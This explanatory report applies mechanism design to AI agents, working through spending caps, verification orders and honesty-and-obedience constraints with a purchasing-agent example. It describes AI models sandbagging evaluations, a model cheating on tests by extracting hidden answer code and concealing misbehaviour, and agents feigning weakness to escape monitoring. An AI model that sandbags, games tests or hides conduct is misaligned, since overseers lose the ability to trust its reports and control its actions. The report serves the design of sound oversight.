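# Mechanism design for AI agents of unknown type: certificates, honesty and obedience

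## The contracting problem and its basic terms

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to set rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. It is used to work out which results the rule-maker can achieve when those people respond in their own interest. Its standard subjects are auctions, taxes and procurement contracts. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies it to AI agents, which are systems that write and run code, manage inboxes or place trades on somebody's behalf. An agent's abilities and aims emerge from training, and no engineer specifies them in advance, so whoever deploys the agent has to guess at both.

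Suppose a company wants an AI agent to buy computing capacity for its projects. It must decide how much the agent may spend without asking and which tools it may use, such as the payment system, the supplier accounts and the power to sign contracts. The right amount to spend differs from project to project. The agent will learn it from the project files, which nobody at the company has time to read, but may be inclined to spend more than a project needs. The company also doesn't know how capable the agent is. It may only be able to fill in a standard order form, or it may be able to negotiate a large multi-year contract. A tight spending limit prevents waste but also blocks the large purchases that some projects need. The company can test the agent first, but if a low score brings looser rules than a high one, a capable agent has a reason to score low.

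The company here is the *principal*, the party that sets the rules and wants the *agent* to act for it. An agent's *type* is everything private about it that governs its behaviour. Bergemann, Morris and Koh use this broad definition, which covers the actions the agent can carry out, its preferences, its beliefs about the world, and how good its information will be once it starts work.

A *mechanism* is the set of rules the principal announces. It specifies what the principal will tell the agent to do after each possible report, and a *reward schedule*, which is the payoff added to each action after each report. A reward of minus infinity prohibits the action. For example, a spending limit is a reward schedule that assigns zero to every amount up to the limit and minus infinity to every amount above it.

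Bergemann and colleagues use *report* to mean any behaviour before deployment on which the rules depend, not just statements. Examples include an evaluation score, a tool call submitted for approval, an interview in which the system describes its abilities, and its record during a trial period. An agent that fails a purchasing test on purpose, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*, has therefore made a false report.

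*Commitment* is the principal's ability to bind itself to follow the announced rules even after it learns the agent's type. If the company promises a higher spending limit for a strong test result, it must grant that limit even if the result leads a manager to think a lower one would be wiser.

An *equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by deviating alone. With a single agent, this means that the agent cannot do better by reporting or acting differently, given its type and the rules. Bergemann and colleagues require only that the behaviour the principal wants be an equilibrium under the rules. Requiring it to be the only equilibrium could help deter collusion among several agents, but they leave that to later work.

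### Why an agent that acts needs both honesty and obedience

The contracting problem arises from two separate gaps in the principal's knowledge. The principal doesn't know what the agent is (hidden information), which causes the problem economists call *adverse selection*, and doesn't know what the agent does (hidden action), which causes *moral hazard*. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), describes both problems using a trustworthy mediator who collects everyone's private information and then recommends an action to each person. Adverse selection is the difficulty of getting people to be honest with the mediator, and moral hazard is the difficulty of getting them to obey the mediator's recommendations.

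Myerson's trading example isolates the honesty problem. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20, with each value equally likely. The mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between the two. A seller whose true value is $0 and who reports it honestly sells for $10 to one kind of buyer and $50 to the other, for an average profit of $30. If he claims $80, he loses the sale to the $20 buyer but gets $90 from the $100 buyer, for an average of $45. He therefore lies, so the rule fails to produce honest reports even though it looks fair.

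*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates hidden action with a gold mine worker whose effort the employer cannot see. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. On a flat wage, the worker gains nothing from effort, so he shirks and the employer gets $1,000 on average. A $100 bonus for a good find makes effort worthwhile and raises the employer's average profit to about $1,433 after the bonus. The employer already knows what kind of worker he is, so the worker has nothing to be dishonest about.

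In an auction, by contrast, the seller does not know how much a bidder is willing to pay. Once the bids are in, the seller hands over the object and collects the money, so the bidder has no further task to perform badly. *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems* accordingly treats a problem as pure adverse selection when the agent's only action is to decide whether to take part.

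The purchasing agent can both misstate its abilities in the test and later place an order other than the one the company would have wanted. The company may well see every order in its accounts, but it cannot tell whether a large order was right for the project, because only the agent has read the files. Much of what is hidden about the agent's conduct is therefore the information it should have acted on.

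A sound mechanism must deter lying and disobedience in combination as well as separately. The combination is called a *double deviation*, a false report followed by disobedience to the recommendation it brings. Suppose the company watches large contracts closely when an agent has tested as capable, and hardly at all when it has tested as weak. A capable agent that reports honestly has no reason to disobey, since the company would catch it. A capable agent that feigns weakness and then obeys gains nothing either, since it gets only small orders. But a capable agent that feigns weakness and then signs a large contract gets what it wants, because the company is hardly watching.

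### The order of events

The principal announces the mechanism first. After that, in the version with one agent, Bergemann and colleagues have events run as follows.

1. Chance settles the agent's type and the state of the world (in the example, what the project needs). The agent learns its type.
2. The agent reports a type. It can claim only those types whose abilities it is able to demonstrate, a restriction that a *verification order* over the types records.
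3. The mechanism replies with a recommendation.
4. The agent receives a private signal about the state. How precise the signal is depends on the agent's true type, whatever it reported.
5. The agent chooses among the actions it can carry out.
6. Rewards follow. The agent's total payoff is its own valuation of the outcome plus the reward attached to that action after that report. The principal receives its own valuation of the outcome.

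The agent receives its signal after the recommendation, so the recommendation must be a plan that names an action for each possible signal. For example, the plan might tell the agent to order a little if the files describe a small project and a lot if they describe a large one. The company never learns which signal the agent received, so obeying must be in the agent's interest after every signal, not just on average. The revelation principle lets the principal limit its search to mechanisms under which the agent reports honestly and then obeys.

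### What "reward" and "preference" mean for an AI system

AI developers usually use "reward" to mean a number used in training. Reinforcement learning makes actions that earn high numbers more likely and actions that earn low numbers less likely. The reward schedule can represent these training rewards, which can take any value on a scale, or permissions, which take only two values, allowed and forbidden. Interpreting it as permissions requires fewer assumptions, because a company can withhold a payment credential from an agent without knowing how the agent works inside. Interpreting it as training also requires assuming that reinforcement changes the agent's choices exactly as adding a term to its payoff would, which may not be true.

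Preferences are harder to specify. In a literal sense, an AI system can be said to prefer whatever its training has reinforced. But developers first train a language model to predict text and then modify it in several further rounds, so even someone who knows every reward used may be unable to say what the finished system pursues. Bergemann and colleagues therefore treat the preference as unknown and give the principal a probability distribution over the possibilities.

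Economists have long used "preference" in a weaker sense, called revealed preference, that implies no desires or experiences. If a system's choices are stable and consistent enough, an observer can describe them as if the system were maximising some quantity, and "preference" is shorthand for that pattern. Whether present systems choose that consistently is an empirical question, and the answer may vary with the prompt, so a system's preference always means the one it shows under given instructions. Bergemann and colleagues also mention a normative reading, in which consistent preferences are a standard that capable systems will tend towards, because an agent with inconsistent preferences would lose money to its competitors in a market.

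The theory relies mostly on the shorthand reading, since the mathematics uses only choices. This reading also lets the theory describe reports as strategic without assuming that the system is scheming. The principal faces the same incentive problem whether or not the system understands what it is doing. A system might underperform in a test because it has worked out what the score is for, but selection could produce the same behavior without that understanding. If developers retrain the versions whose misconduct they detect and keep the others, the remaining versions are those that misbehave only where nobody is looking.

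### How the contract differs from employment

The gold-mine bonus costs the employer about $67 on average, which limits what an employer can offer. For an AI agent, the reward may be a number in a training run or an entry in a table of permissions. Bergemann and colleagues therefore leave rewards out of the principal's payoff, and in places let them grow without bound. The theory's optimistic conclusions about AI agents come largely from this assumption.

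An employee can also refuse the job. In Myerson's trading example, a buyer who values the object at $20 will not pay more than $20, and every workable plan has to respect this limit, which economists call a participation constraint. There is no such constraint in the order of events above, because the agent never accepts or declines the contract and has no agreed outside option to compare it with. The agent's behavior depends only on differences between the options inside the mechanism, so adding the same amount to every reward after every report would not change what the agent does.

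Instead, measurement limits the principal, because a reward can depend only on what the principal can observe. If the company could measure both the order and the project's needs exactly, it could set a reward for every combination of the two and get exactly the purchases it wants. If it could measure neither, rewards would be useless. The interesting cases lie in between. In the most common one, the principal sees the action but not the state.

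### The quadratic setting

For worked examples Bergemann and colleagues use one simple pair of formulas. Let θ be the amount a project needs, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely, and let a be the amount the agent spends. Then

- the principal loses (a − θ)²;
- the agent loses (a − θ − b)².

The principal wants a = θ, while the agent wants a = θ + b, where b is the agent's *bias*. Squaring the errors penalizes large ones disproportionately more than small ones.

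An agent free to do as it likes spends θ + b on every project, which gives the company a loss of b² each time, or 0.0625 when b = 0.25. If the company instead does without the agent and fixes one amount for all projects, its best choice is one half, with an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. An unrestrained agent with a bias of 0.25 is therefore still worth having, but one with a bias of 0.3 is not, because the loss is then 0.09.

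Now suppose the company imposes a *cap* of 0.7, the highest action the agent may take. The agent with bias 0.25 still overspends by 0.25 on projects that need less than 0.45, and spends exactly 0.7 on all the others. On a project that needs 0.6, the cap reduces the overspending from 0.25 to 0.1. On a project that needs 1, the agent now underspends by 0.3, a larger error than the 0.25 it would have made without the cap. The average loss over all projects still drops to about 0.042, so the cap is worth imposing. A company that knew b could tune the cap to it, but b is part of the agent's unknown type, as is the largest order the agent can place.

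Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is oversimplified. It represents a misaligned agent as one that wants somewhat more of the same thing, by the same margin in every situation. The formulas would poorly fit an agent with a completely different aim, such as one that bought capacity to copy itself elsewhere.

### Where the theory comes from

The basic results are about four decades old. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, traces the first version of the revelation principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973 and credits several economists with extending it independently. Myerson (1982), in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems*, brought honest reporting and obedient action into a single framework. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*,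 studied agents whose true type limits what they can say, and asked when the revelation principle still holds under that restriction. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, studied bidders who know something about one another that the seller does not, and worked out when the seller can use this to earn as much as if it knew what every bidder would pay. In January 2026 Rauba and colleagues urged machine-learning researchers to treat systems of language-model agents as principal-agent problems. The paper by Bergemann and colleagues, a preliminary draft dated 2 September 2026, combines obedience from Myerson, limited claims from Green and Laffont, and Cremer and McLean's idea of paying each agent according to what the others report.

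## Listing the possible agents and what each can prove

The company's first task is to list the agents it might be dealing with. Bergemann and colleagues write the four parts of an agent's type as follows:

t = (A[t], u[t], h[t], π[t])

- A[t] is the set of *feasible actions*, meaning everything the agent is able to do. One action can be a whole course of conduct, such as collecting three quotes, haggling over them and signing a contract.
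- u[t] is the *payoff*, a number for every combination of action and state. In the quadratic setting, the bias b determines it completely.
- h[t] is the agent's *belief about the state* before it starts work, for example that six projects in ten are small.
- π[t] is the *information structure*. It gives the probability of each signal in each state, and so measures how well the agent reads the project files.

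The agent's capability consists of its feasible actions and its information structure, and its payoff describes its alignment. The company and the agent may disagree about how common large projects are, but the agent must not rule out anything the company considers possible. They must also agree on how accurate each type's signals are.

The company assigns a probability to every type on the list. It can get these probabilities wrong and still keep the agent honest, because the agent's incentives depend only on its own type and the rules. Leaving a type off the list is more serious, because the theory doesn't guarantee how an agent of that type will behave.

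### Comparing what two agents know

Two agents' abilities are easy to compare when one can do everything the other can and more. To compare what agents know, economists use *Blackwell dominance*. One source of information dominates another if someone with the first could reproduce the second by adding noise.

Suppose agent X judges a project's size correctly 90% of the time and agent Y 70% of the time, whatever the true size. If X reverses a random quarter of its judgements, it will be right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time. X can therefore behave exactly like an agent with Y's information. Y cannot imitate X, because reversing its judgements at random will not make them more accurate.

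Blackwell dominance does not rank every pair of agents. Suppose one agent recognises every large project but mistakes half of the small ones for large, while another recognises every small project but mistakes half of the large ones for small. When the first agent judges a project to be small, it is certainly right, whereas the second can never be certain that a project is small. The reverse holds for large projects, so neither agent can reproduce what the other knows.

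### The verification order

The verification order is written t ⊵ t̂, which means that type t can pass every evaluation that type t̂ can pass, so t can pose as t̂. The *claim set* C(t) contains every type t̂ such that t ⊵ t̂.

Bergemann and colleagues require the order to have two properties. *Reflexivity* means that t ⊵ t, so every agent can at least prove what it really is. *Transitivity* means that if t can pass for t′, and t′ can pass for t″, then t can pass for t″. Both properties hold if each agent has a collection of certificates that it can withhold but not forge. One agent can then pass for another whenever its collection includes the other's. Every collection includes itself, and if one collection includes a second, and the second includes a third, then the first includes the third.

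In the simplest case, capability determines the order, so t ⊵ t̂ holds exactly when t can take every action that t̂ can and t's information dominates t̂'s. The table applies this to five purchasing agents that read the files equally well and so differ only in their preferences and the actions they can take.

| Agent | What it can do | Types it can claim to be |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Fill in the standard order form | Basic |
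| Intermediate | The above, and compare quotes | Basic, intermediate |
| Advanced | The above, and negotiate a multi-year contract | Basic, intermediate, advanced |
| Expert with bias 0 | The above, and resell unused capacity | All five |
| Expert with bias 0.25 | The same as the other expert | All five |

The advanced agent can pass for the intermediate or basic one, and the intermediate agent can pass for the basic one. The two experts can pass for each other, because a test shows only what an agent can do, and both experts can do the same things. If the company asks for a modest order in a test, the expert with bias 0.25 can place one. The company therefore cannot obtain a certificate of low bias, and if it wants an honest answer about bias, it has to give the experts an incentive to be honest.

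A certificate of ability can still carry indirect information about preferences. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) discusses a seller who can verify that a buyer is a student but not how much the buyer is willing to pay. Verifying student status helps the seller if students tend to value the goods differently from other people. For the same reason, the best spending caps depend on whether more capable agents tend to be more biased or less.

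The order also depends on which tests the company has. If the company has no negotiation test, the intermediate agent passes every test the advanced agent passes, so it can claim to be advanced. With no tests, every agent can claim to be any other, which is the usual assumption in mechanism design.

The company only needs tests against lies that would benefit the agent under the rule in force. Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo (2019), in *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money*, call all other false reports harmless. They cite earlier work on a government that auctions business licences and can check whether the winner has enough goods in stock. This check stops bidders from bidding too high, but not too low. Similarly, a sound test stops the purchasing company's agents from overstating their ability, which is the only lie they gain from if higher scores bring higher limits. If higher scores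 bring lower limits, agents gain by understating their ability, and an ordinary test doesn't prevent that.

### Why transitivity matters

Transitivity can fail when the evaluator can detect underperformance. Suppose three agents' best possible scores on a purchasing test are 90, 70 and 50. The company never notices a drop of 20 points but always catches a drop of 40. The 90-point agent can then pass for the 70-point agent, and the 70-point agent for the 50-point agent, but the 90-point agent cannot pass for the 50-point agent.

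The company wants to give the 90-point agent a small spending limit, because that agent could do the most damage. It wants to give the other two a large limit. All three agents prefer a large limit to a small one and a small one to no access. The company can get what it wants by announcing that an agent that scores 90 will get no access, one that scores 70 will get a small limit, and one that scores 50 will get a large limit.

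| True score | Scores the agent can produce | Score it chooses | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 or 70 | 70 | Small limit |
| 70 | 70 or 50 | 50 | Large limit |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | Large limit |

The rule works only because two of the agents underperform. To get the same result with honest scores, a rule would have to give a small limit for a score of 90 and a large one for 70 or 50. But then the agent capable of 90 would score 70 to get the large limit. So no rule that bases limits on scores alone can produce the same result with honest scores.

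Green and Laffont used an example with this structure to show that the revelation principle can fail. The principle normally lets the designer replace an agent's lie with an honest report that brings the same outcome. Here, the 70-point agent gets its large limit by scoring 50, which the 90-point agent cannot do undetected. If the company instead gives the large limit for a score of 70, the 90-point agent can get it too. Green and Laffont found that honest mechanisms are sufficient under their "nested range condition", which Ball and Kattwinkel point out is equivalent to transitivity. Without it, a designer who considers only honest mechanisms may miss rules that would work.

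Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, restores the revelation principle in full by separating what the agent claims from the evidence it must show. The agent first states its type without proof. The mechanism then specifies an outcome and the evidence required to receive it. In the purchasing example, the 70-point agent truthfully reports its type, and the company tells it to produce a score of 50 in return for the large limit. A 90-point agent that made the same claim would face the same demand and could not meet it. Oddly, the company must ask an honest agent to underperform.

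Rewards can also solve the problem in this case. In Strausz's version of the example, the agent at the top of the chain values the worse outcome at 10 and the better one at 15. If the company adds a reward of 5 for a score of 90, the 90-point agent gets 15 whether it is honest or not, so honesty becomes optimal. No other agent can score 90, so the reward doesn't tempt the others. This would be an easy solution for an AI agent that the company could reward without giving up anything of value.

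It does not always work, however. *Mechanism Design* (Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues, 2012) solves a similar example with a payment, but in other cases a rule that uses payments and lets agents lie can achieve a result that no honest rule can. Finding the cheapest such rule can be computationally intractable, even if each type has only two false reports available. The paper does give an efficient method for types arranged along a line, where each can pass only for the next, as the three agents do here.

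They also show that catching only large lies may achieve very little. In voting, for instance, even if a voter can misstate a ranking only by swapping two neighbouring candidates, the designer can get honest votes under no more voting rules than if voters could submit any ranking. One-sided verification has proved much more useful, as in a scheduling system where a machine can claim to be slower than it is but not faster.

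The verification order for AI agents is one-sided in this way. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that techniques for bringing out hidden abilities might refine it further by deterring some kinds of sandbagging. These techniques would help the company by shrinking the agents' claim sets. But a technique that detected only gross underperformance could also break transitivity, and the company could then no longer limit its search to honest mechanisms.

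### Tests that catch a lie only some of the time

Most real checks catch a given lie only some of the time. Ball and Kattwinkel therefore replace the yes-or-no order with probabilities. In their model, the agent reports a type and the principal then chooses a pass–fail test. The agent sees the test and privately decides whether to try. If it tries, its chance of passing depends on its type and the test; otherwise, it fails for certain. The principal sees the result but not whether the agent tried.

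This freedom to fail makes the model one-sided. Suppose there is a single test that one type can always pass and another always fails. The principal can reserve a desirable good for the type that can pass, but not for the type that can't, because the able type would then fail on purpose. Ball and Kattwinkel borrow an example from Myerson, in which a good pianist can play badly on purpose but a bad pianist cannot play well.

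Their *authentication rate*, written α(θ′|θ), is the probability that an agent of type θ passes the check for type θ′. In the example above, α(50|90) is the chance that the 90-point agent passes for the 50-point one. Suppose an honest agent always passes the check for its own type. Then each type's check is the best available for telling it apart from all the others if, for every three types, the rates satisfy an inequality such as

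α(50|90) ≥ α(70|90) × α(50|70).

If each of the two smaller pretences succeeds 80% of the time, the larger one must succeed at least 64% of the time. With the sharp threshold used earlier, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 1 × 1, so the inequality fails. When every rate is either 0 or 1, the inequality reduces to transitivity.

A check that is steadily better at catching larger lies can satisfy the condition. For example, if a lie of size d escapes detection with probability e^(−d), then two such lies both escape with probability e^(−2d), the same probability as for one lie of size 2d.

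When the condition holds, the principal can use one fixed test for each reported type and only has to decide what follows a pass or a failure. When it does not hold, the best test for a type may depend on the rule the principal wants to enforce, so the principal has to choose tests and outcomes together.

Deterrence depends on both the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. Suppose honesty is worth 10 to an agent and a successful lie is worth 15. If the company detects a lie, it withdraws all access, which leaves the agent with 0. With a detection probability of p, a lie is worth 15(1 − p) on average, so the agent will lie unless the company catches at least one lie in three. If the company can also fine the agent, a detection rate of 1% is enough, as long as the fine is at least 485.

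Caragiannis and colleagues prove more generally that the designer can enforce any rule if every lie has some chance of detection and payments can be as large as necessary. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) describes the same trade-off for audits of reported competence, where the options range from checking everybody to auditing rarely under the threat of a huge penalty.

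Ferraioli and Ventre (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, doubt that a designer could enforce fines as large as some of these results require. Their model allows for faulty equipment, such as a GPS logger that detects a false location report only if it is off by more than the device's measurement error.

A developer that uses training penalties might therefore need to catch lies only rarely. A deployed agent may have nothing to lose except its permissions, in which case the company in the example needs to catch a third of all lies. These calculations also assume that honest agents never fail the check. If they sometimes do, severe penalties will fall on them too, and the company will lock out agents it would want to use.

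### Whether agents can hide ability but not fake it

The verification order for AI agents depends on the claim that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one. There is good evidence that agents can hide abilities. Bergemann and colleagues note that models have underperformed on evaluations when high scores led to restrictions. A low score therefore does not show that an agent is incapable.

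An agent may be able to fake an ability by cheating on the test that measures it. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

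| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors, but it based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

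If an agent can get at a test's answers, passing the test shows only that it either has the ability or can find the answers. A weaker agent that is good at finding flaws in tests can then pass for a stronger one, so its claim set grows to include types it should not be able to imitate. Finding such flaws is itself an ability, and perhaps a worrying one, but it doesn't show a company whether the agent can negotiate a contract with a supplier, where there is no answer file to find.

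Contaminated coding benchmarks have a similar weakness. If a model's training data included the problems and their solutions, the model may pass by reproducing a memorised solution. This breaks no rule, and a search for cheating would find nothing. But the pass is weak evidence of how the model would handle a problem it has not seen.

Before treating a pass as a certificate, an evaluator has to rule out ways to pass without the ability being tested. It should state precisely what that ability is, keep the answers and scoring code out of the agent's reach, and use problems written after the model's training data was collected. It should then read the record of how the agent obtained each pass. It can also run the test on systems known to lack the ability. If they pass too, passing does not certify the ability. The evaluator also needs enough different problems to rule out luck. The company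 must deploy the same system that the evaluator tested, with the same tools, since a change in either could change what the agent can do.

For a certificate, cheating should count as failure. This may underrate a model that could have solved the task legitimately, but a certificate only needs to establish a minimum. On METR's figures, that minimum would be closer to 5 hours, the bottom of the interval, than to 11.3 hours. Even this assumes that METR detected all the cheating, and METR itself has doubts about the measurement, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the number.

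The developer may also be able to withhold a certificate. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Better tests would still not produce a certificate of good preferences, because a badly aligned agent capable enough to hide its misconduct could produce the same clean record as a well-aligned one. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had overt undesirable tendencies, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such conduct. It said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer of these tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection.

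## Writing constraints for honest reports and obedient actions

Once the company has listed the possible agents and what each can prove, it can write the contract. In the simplest kind of contract, the company asks the agent only for its type. Bergemann and colleagues call this a *direct mechanism* and define it by two rules.

- The *recommendation rule*, γ, gives the plan that the company recommends after each reported type. It may choose among several plans at random, although with a single agent the company gains nothing from randomising.
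- The *reward schedule*, r, gives the reward r(t̂, a, θ) for taking action a in state θ after reporting type t̂. When the company cannot observe the state, θ drops out.

These rules must satisfy two conditions. *Action feasibility* means the company recommends only actions the reported type can carry out, so it cannot tell a basic agent to negotiate a multi-year contract. *Incentive compatibility* means the agent does at least as well by reporting honestly and then obeying as by doing anything else it could do.

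### Why the recommendation is a plan

The agent reads the project files only after receiving its recommendation, so recommending a single amount would waste what it learns from them. Suppose projects need either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and suppliers sell only those two amounts. In the quadratic setting, if the agent always orders 0.2, the company loses 0.36 on each large project, or 0.18 on average across all projects. With a plan to order 0.2 for small projects and 0.8 for large ones, the company loses nothing if the agent reads the files correctly and obeys.

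The company doesn't have to ask what is in the files, because it can tell from the agent's order. But the agent must be willing to follow the plan whatever it reads in them. For example, an agent with a bias of 0.4 wants 0.6 for a small project and 1.2 for a large one.

| Project | Agent's loss from ordering 0.2 | Agent's loss from ordering 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Large | 1.00 | 0.16 |

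Without rewards, this agent orders 0.8 every time. A bonus of at least 0.12 for ordering 0.2 makes the agent willing to do so for small projects, but a bonus above 0.84 makes it order 0.2 for large projects too. Any bonus between 0.12 and 0.84 therefore makes it follow the whole plan, even though the company never sees the files.

### Honesty and obedience in one inequality

To check incentive compatibility, the company calculates each type's payoff from reporting honestly and obeying. This must be at least as high as the payoff the type would get from any false report it can support, combined with any way of acting afterwards.

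In symbols, let a be the plan recommended to an agent that reports its true type t, and let â be the plan recommended after a report of t̂. Let d be any rule for choosing an action on the basis of the recommended plan and the signal s. For every type t, every t̂ in C(t) and every rule d that uses only actions in A[t], the mechanism must satisfy

E[u[t](a(s), θ) + r(t, a(s), θ)] ≥ E[u[t](d(â, s), θ) + r(t̂, d(â, s), θ)].

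E is the average over states, signals and any random choice of plan. Both sides use the agent's true beliefs h[t] and true information structure π[t], because a false report changes the plan and the rewards but neither of these. For example, an agent that reads files correctly 90% of the time but reports only 70% keeps its 90% accuracy after lying, and can use the extra accuracy to choose whichever action gives it the highest reward.

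Setting t̂ = t leaves only the obedience constraints. Setting d(â, s) = â(s), so that the agent follows whatever plan it receives, leaves only the honesty constraints. The full inequality also covers every double deviation, in which the agent both misreports its type and departs from the plan.

### Why honest direct mechanisms are enough

By the revelation principle, any outcome that some mechanism can produce in equilibrium is also the outcome of honest and obedient play in a direct mechanism. This covers much more elaborate mechanisms that the company could use, such as a series of tests and interviews with a different response to every result.

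The version in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes covers only reports, and the notes cite Myerson for a more general form in which agents also act. That form comes from Myerson's 1982 paper on principal-agent problems and Françoise Forges's 1986 work. *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication* credits Myerson and Forges with the concept of *communication equilibrium*, which describes everything players can achieve by exchanging messages before they act.

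The proof builds the agent's lies and disobedience into the rules. Suppose the company sets a limit of $10,000 per project for agents that score high on a purchasing test. It gives low scorers a limit of $50,000 and advises them to spend $30,000. A strong agent that likes spending will score low on purpose, ignore the advice and spend $50,000. The company can get the same result without the deception by asking the agent for its type and recommending $50,000 if the agent reports that it is strong. The agent then has no reason to lie or disobey.

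The general proof starts with any mechanism. Each type t has a set X(t) of messages it can send, such as test performances or interview answers. Bergemann and colleagues require these sets to be nested, meaning that if t can pass for t̂, then t can send every message that t̂ can. The mechanism replies to each message and attaches rewards to the actions that follow. The proof then fixes an equilibrium in which type t sends the message x(t).

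1. **Copy the message.** The company asks the agent for its type. After a report of t̂, it works out the message x(t̂) that this type would have sent and draws a reply just as the original mechanism would.
2. **Copy the action.** It works out what type t̂ would have done after that reply for each possible signal. It recommends this as the plan and attaches the rewards that the original mechanism attached after x(t̂).
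3. **Check feasibility.** Type t̂ took these actions in the original equilibrium, so it is able to carry them out.
4. **Check the outcome.** If every type is honest and obeys, each one acts as it did before and receives the same rewards.
5. **Check the deviations.** Suppose type t could gain by reporting t̂ and then departing from the plan. Since t can pass for t̂, it could have sent x(t̂) in the original mechanism. It would have received the same reply and could have departed from t̂'s behaviour in the same way, for the same gain. The original behaviour would then not have been an equilibrium, which contradicts the starting point.

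The proof uses transitivity in the other direction, to show that a direct mechanism is one of the mechanisms the principle covers. In a direct mechanism, the messages are reported types, so X(t) is the claim set C(t). For these sets to be nested, C(t) must contain C(t̂) whenever t can pass for t̂, which is the definition of transitivity. In the earlier example with scores of 90, 70 and 50, where transitivity doesn't hold, step 5 is the step that fails.

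In his Nobel lecture, Myerson explains step 5 by saying that an agent with a reason to lie to the mediator would already have had a reason to lie to itself about its best strategy. The principle therefore doesn't make agents behave better, and the strong agent in the spending example still spends $50,000. An honest contract has to give each agent at least as much as it could get by lying, and the company has to count this as part of the contract's cost.

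The company then has far fewer mechanisms to search. As *Generalized Principal-Agency* (2022) recounts, Myerson showed that when the lists of types and actions are finite, the best honest and obedient mechanism in his setting solves a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers handle routinely.

The proof assumes that agents maximise expected payoff. *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (2021) studies agents that distort probabilities, for instance by giving too much weight to rare events, and gives an example where a mechanism achieves a result that no honest direct mechanism can. If an AI agent distorts probabilities in a similar way, a company that considers only direct mechanisms could miss useful contracts. The proof also covers only one round of communication. *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) shows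 that the principle can fail with several stages, while *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) proves a version for AI agents over many periods.

### What changes for AI agents

Myerson (1982) assumes that an agent can claim to be any type and that the principal knows which actions each agent can take. Bergemann and colleagues drop both assumptions.

Restricting reports helps the company because it leaves fewer lies to deter. If any of the five purchasing agents listed earlier could claim to be any other, the company would have to deter 20 false reports. The verification order reduces this to 11, because the intermediate agent can make one false report, the advanced agent two and each expert four.

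Private action sets make the company's task harder because an agent that misreports its type can still choose any action in its true set, A[t], not just those available to the reported type. For example, an expert that poses as a basic agent can still negotiate contracts. A contract that considers only a basic agent's actions therefore leaves out the most dangerous thing that an agent reporting "basic" might do.

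### A double deviation, worked through

The following illustration has two types of purchasing agent and three actions:

- s: submit a draft order for approval
- m: make a standard order without approval
- d: do a multi-year deal without approval

The strong agent can take all three actions, while the weak agent can take only s and m. The strong agent can pass for the weak one, but not vice versa. The company wants the strong agent to choose s and the weak agent to choose m, and it sets these rewards.

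| Report | Reward for s | Reward for m | Reward for d |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strong" | 4 | 0 | Prohibited |
| "Weak" | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The strong agent values d at 5 and the other actions at 0. The weak agent values both of its actions at 0, so it does as the company wants and takes m for a reward of 3. The strong agent has the following options.

| Strong agent's behaviour | Own valuation | Reward | Total |
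|---|---|---|---|
| Reports "strong" and takes s, as recommended | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Reports "strong" and takes m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports "weak" and takes m, as recommended | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Reports "weak" and takes d | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Lying alone lowers the strong agent's payoff by 1, and disobeying alone lowers it by 4, but doing both raises it by 1. If the company checked only whether honest agents obey and whether obedient agents report honestly, it would find nothing wrong with this contract.

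The company can fix it by also prohibiting d after a report of "weak". The strong agent's best payoff from lying then falls to 3, so it reports honestly and takes s. The company loses nothing, because a truly weak agent could not have taken d anyway.

Other repairs require the company to know more about the agent's preferences. A penalty of 1 for taking d after a report of "weak" would remove the gain from this double deviation, but if the strong agent valued d at 20, the penalty would have to be 16. Raising the reward for s after a report of "strong" has the same drawback. A prohibition works however much the agent values the deal.

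The company should therefore block even the actions that the reported type supposedly cannot take. An agent that has just failed a negotiation test may have failed on purpose, so the company should still withhold the power to sign contracts. Bergemann and colleagues go further in their general construction and prohibit, after each report, every action that the recommended plan never uses. This leaves a dishonest agent with fewer options without making an honest one worse off. A company can do the same by listing what each agent may do and refusing everything else, instead of trying to list every dangerous action.

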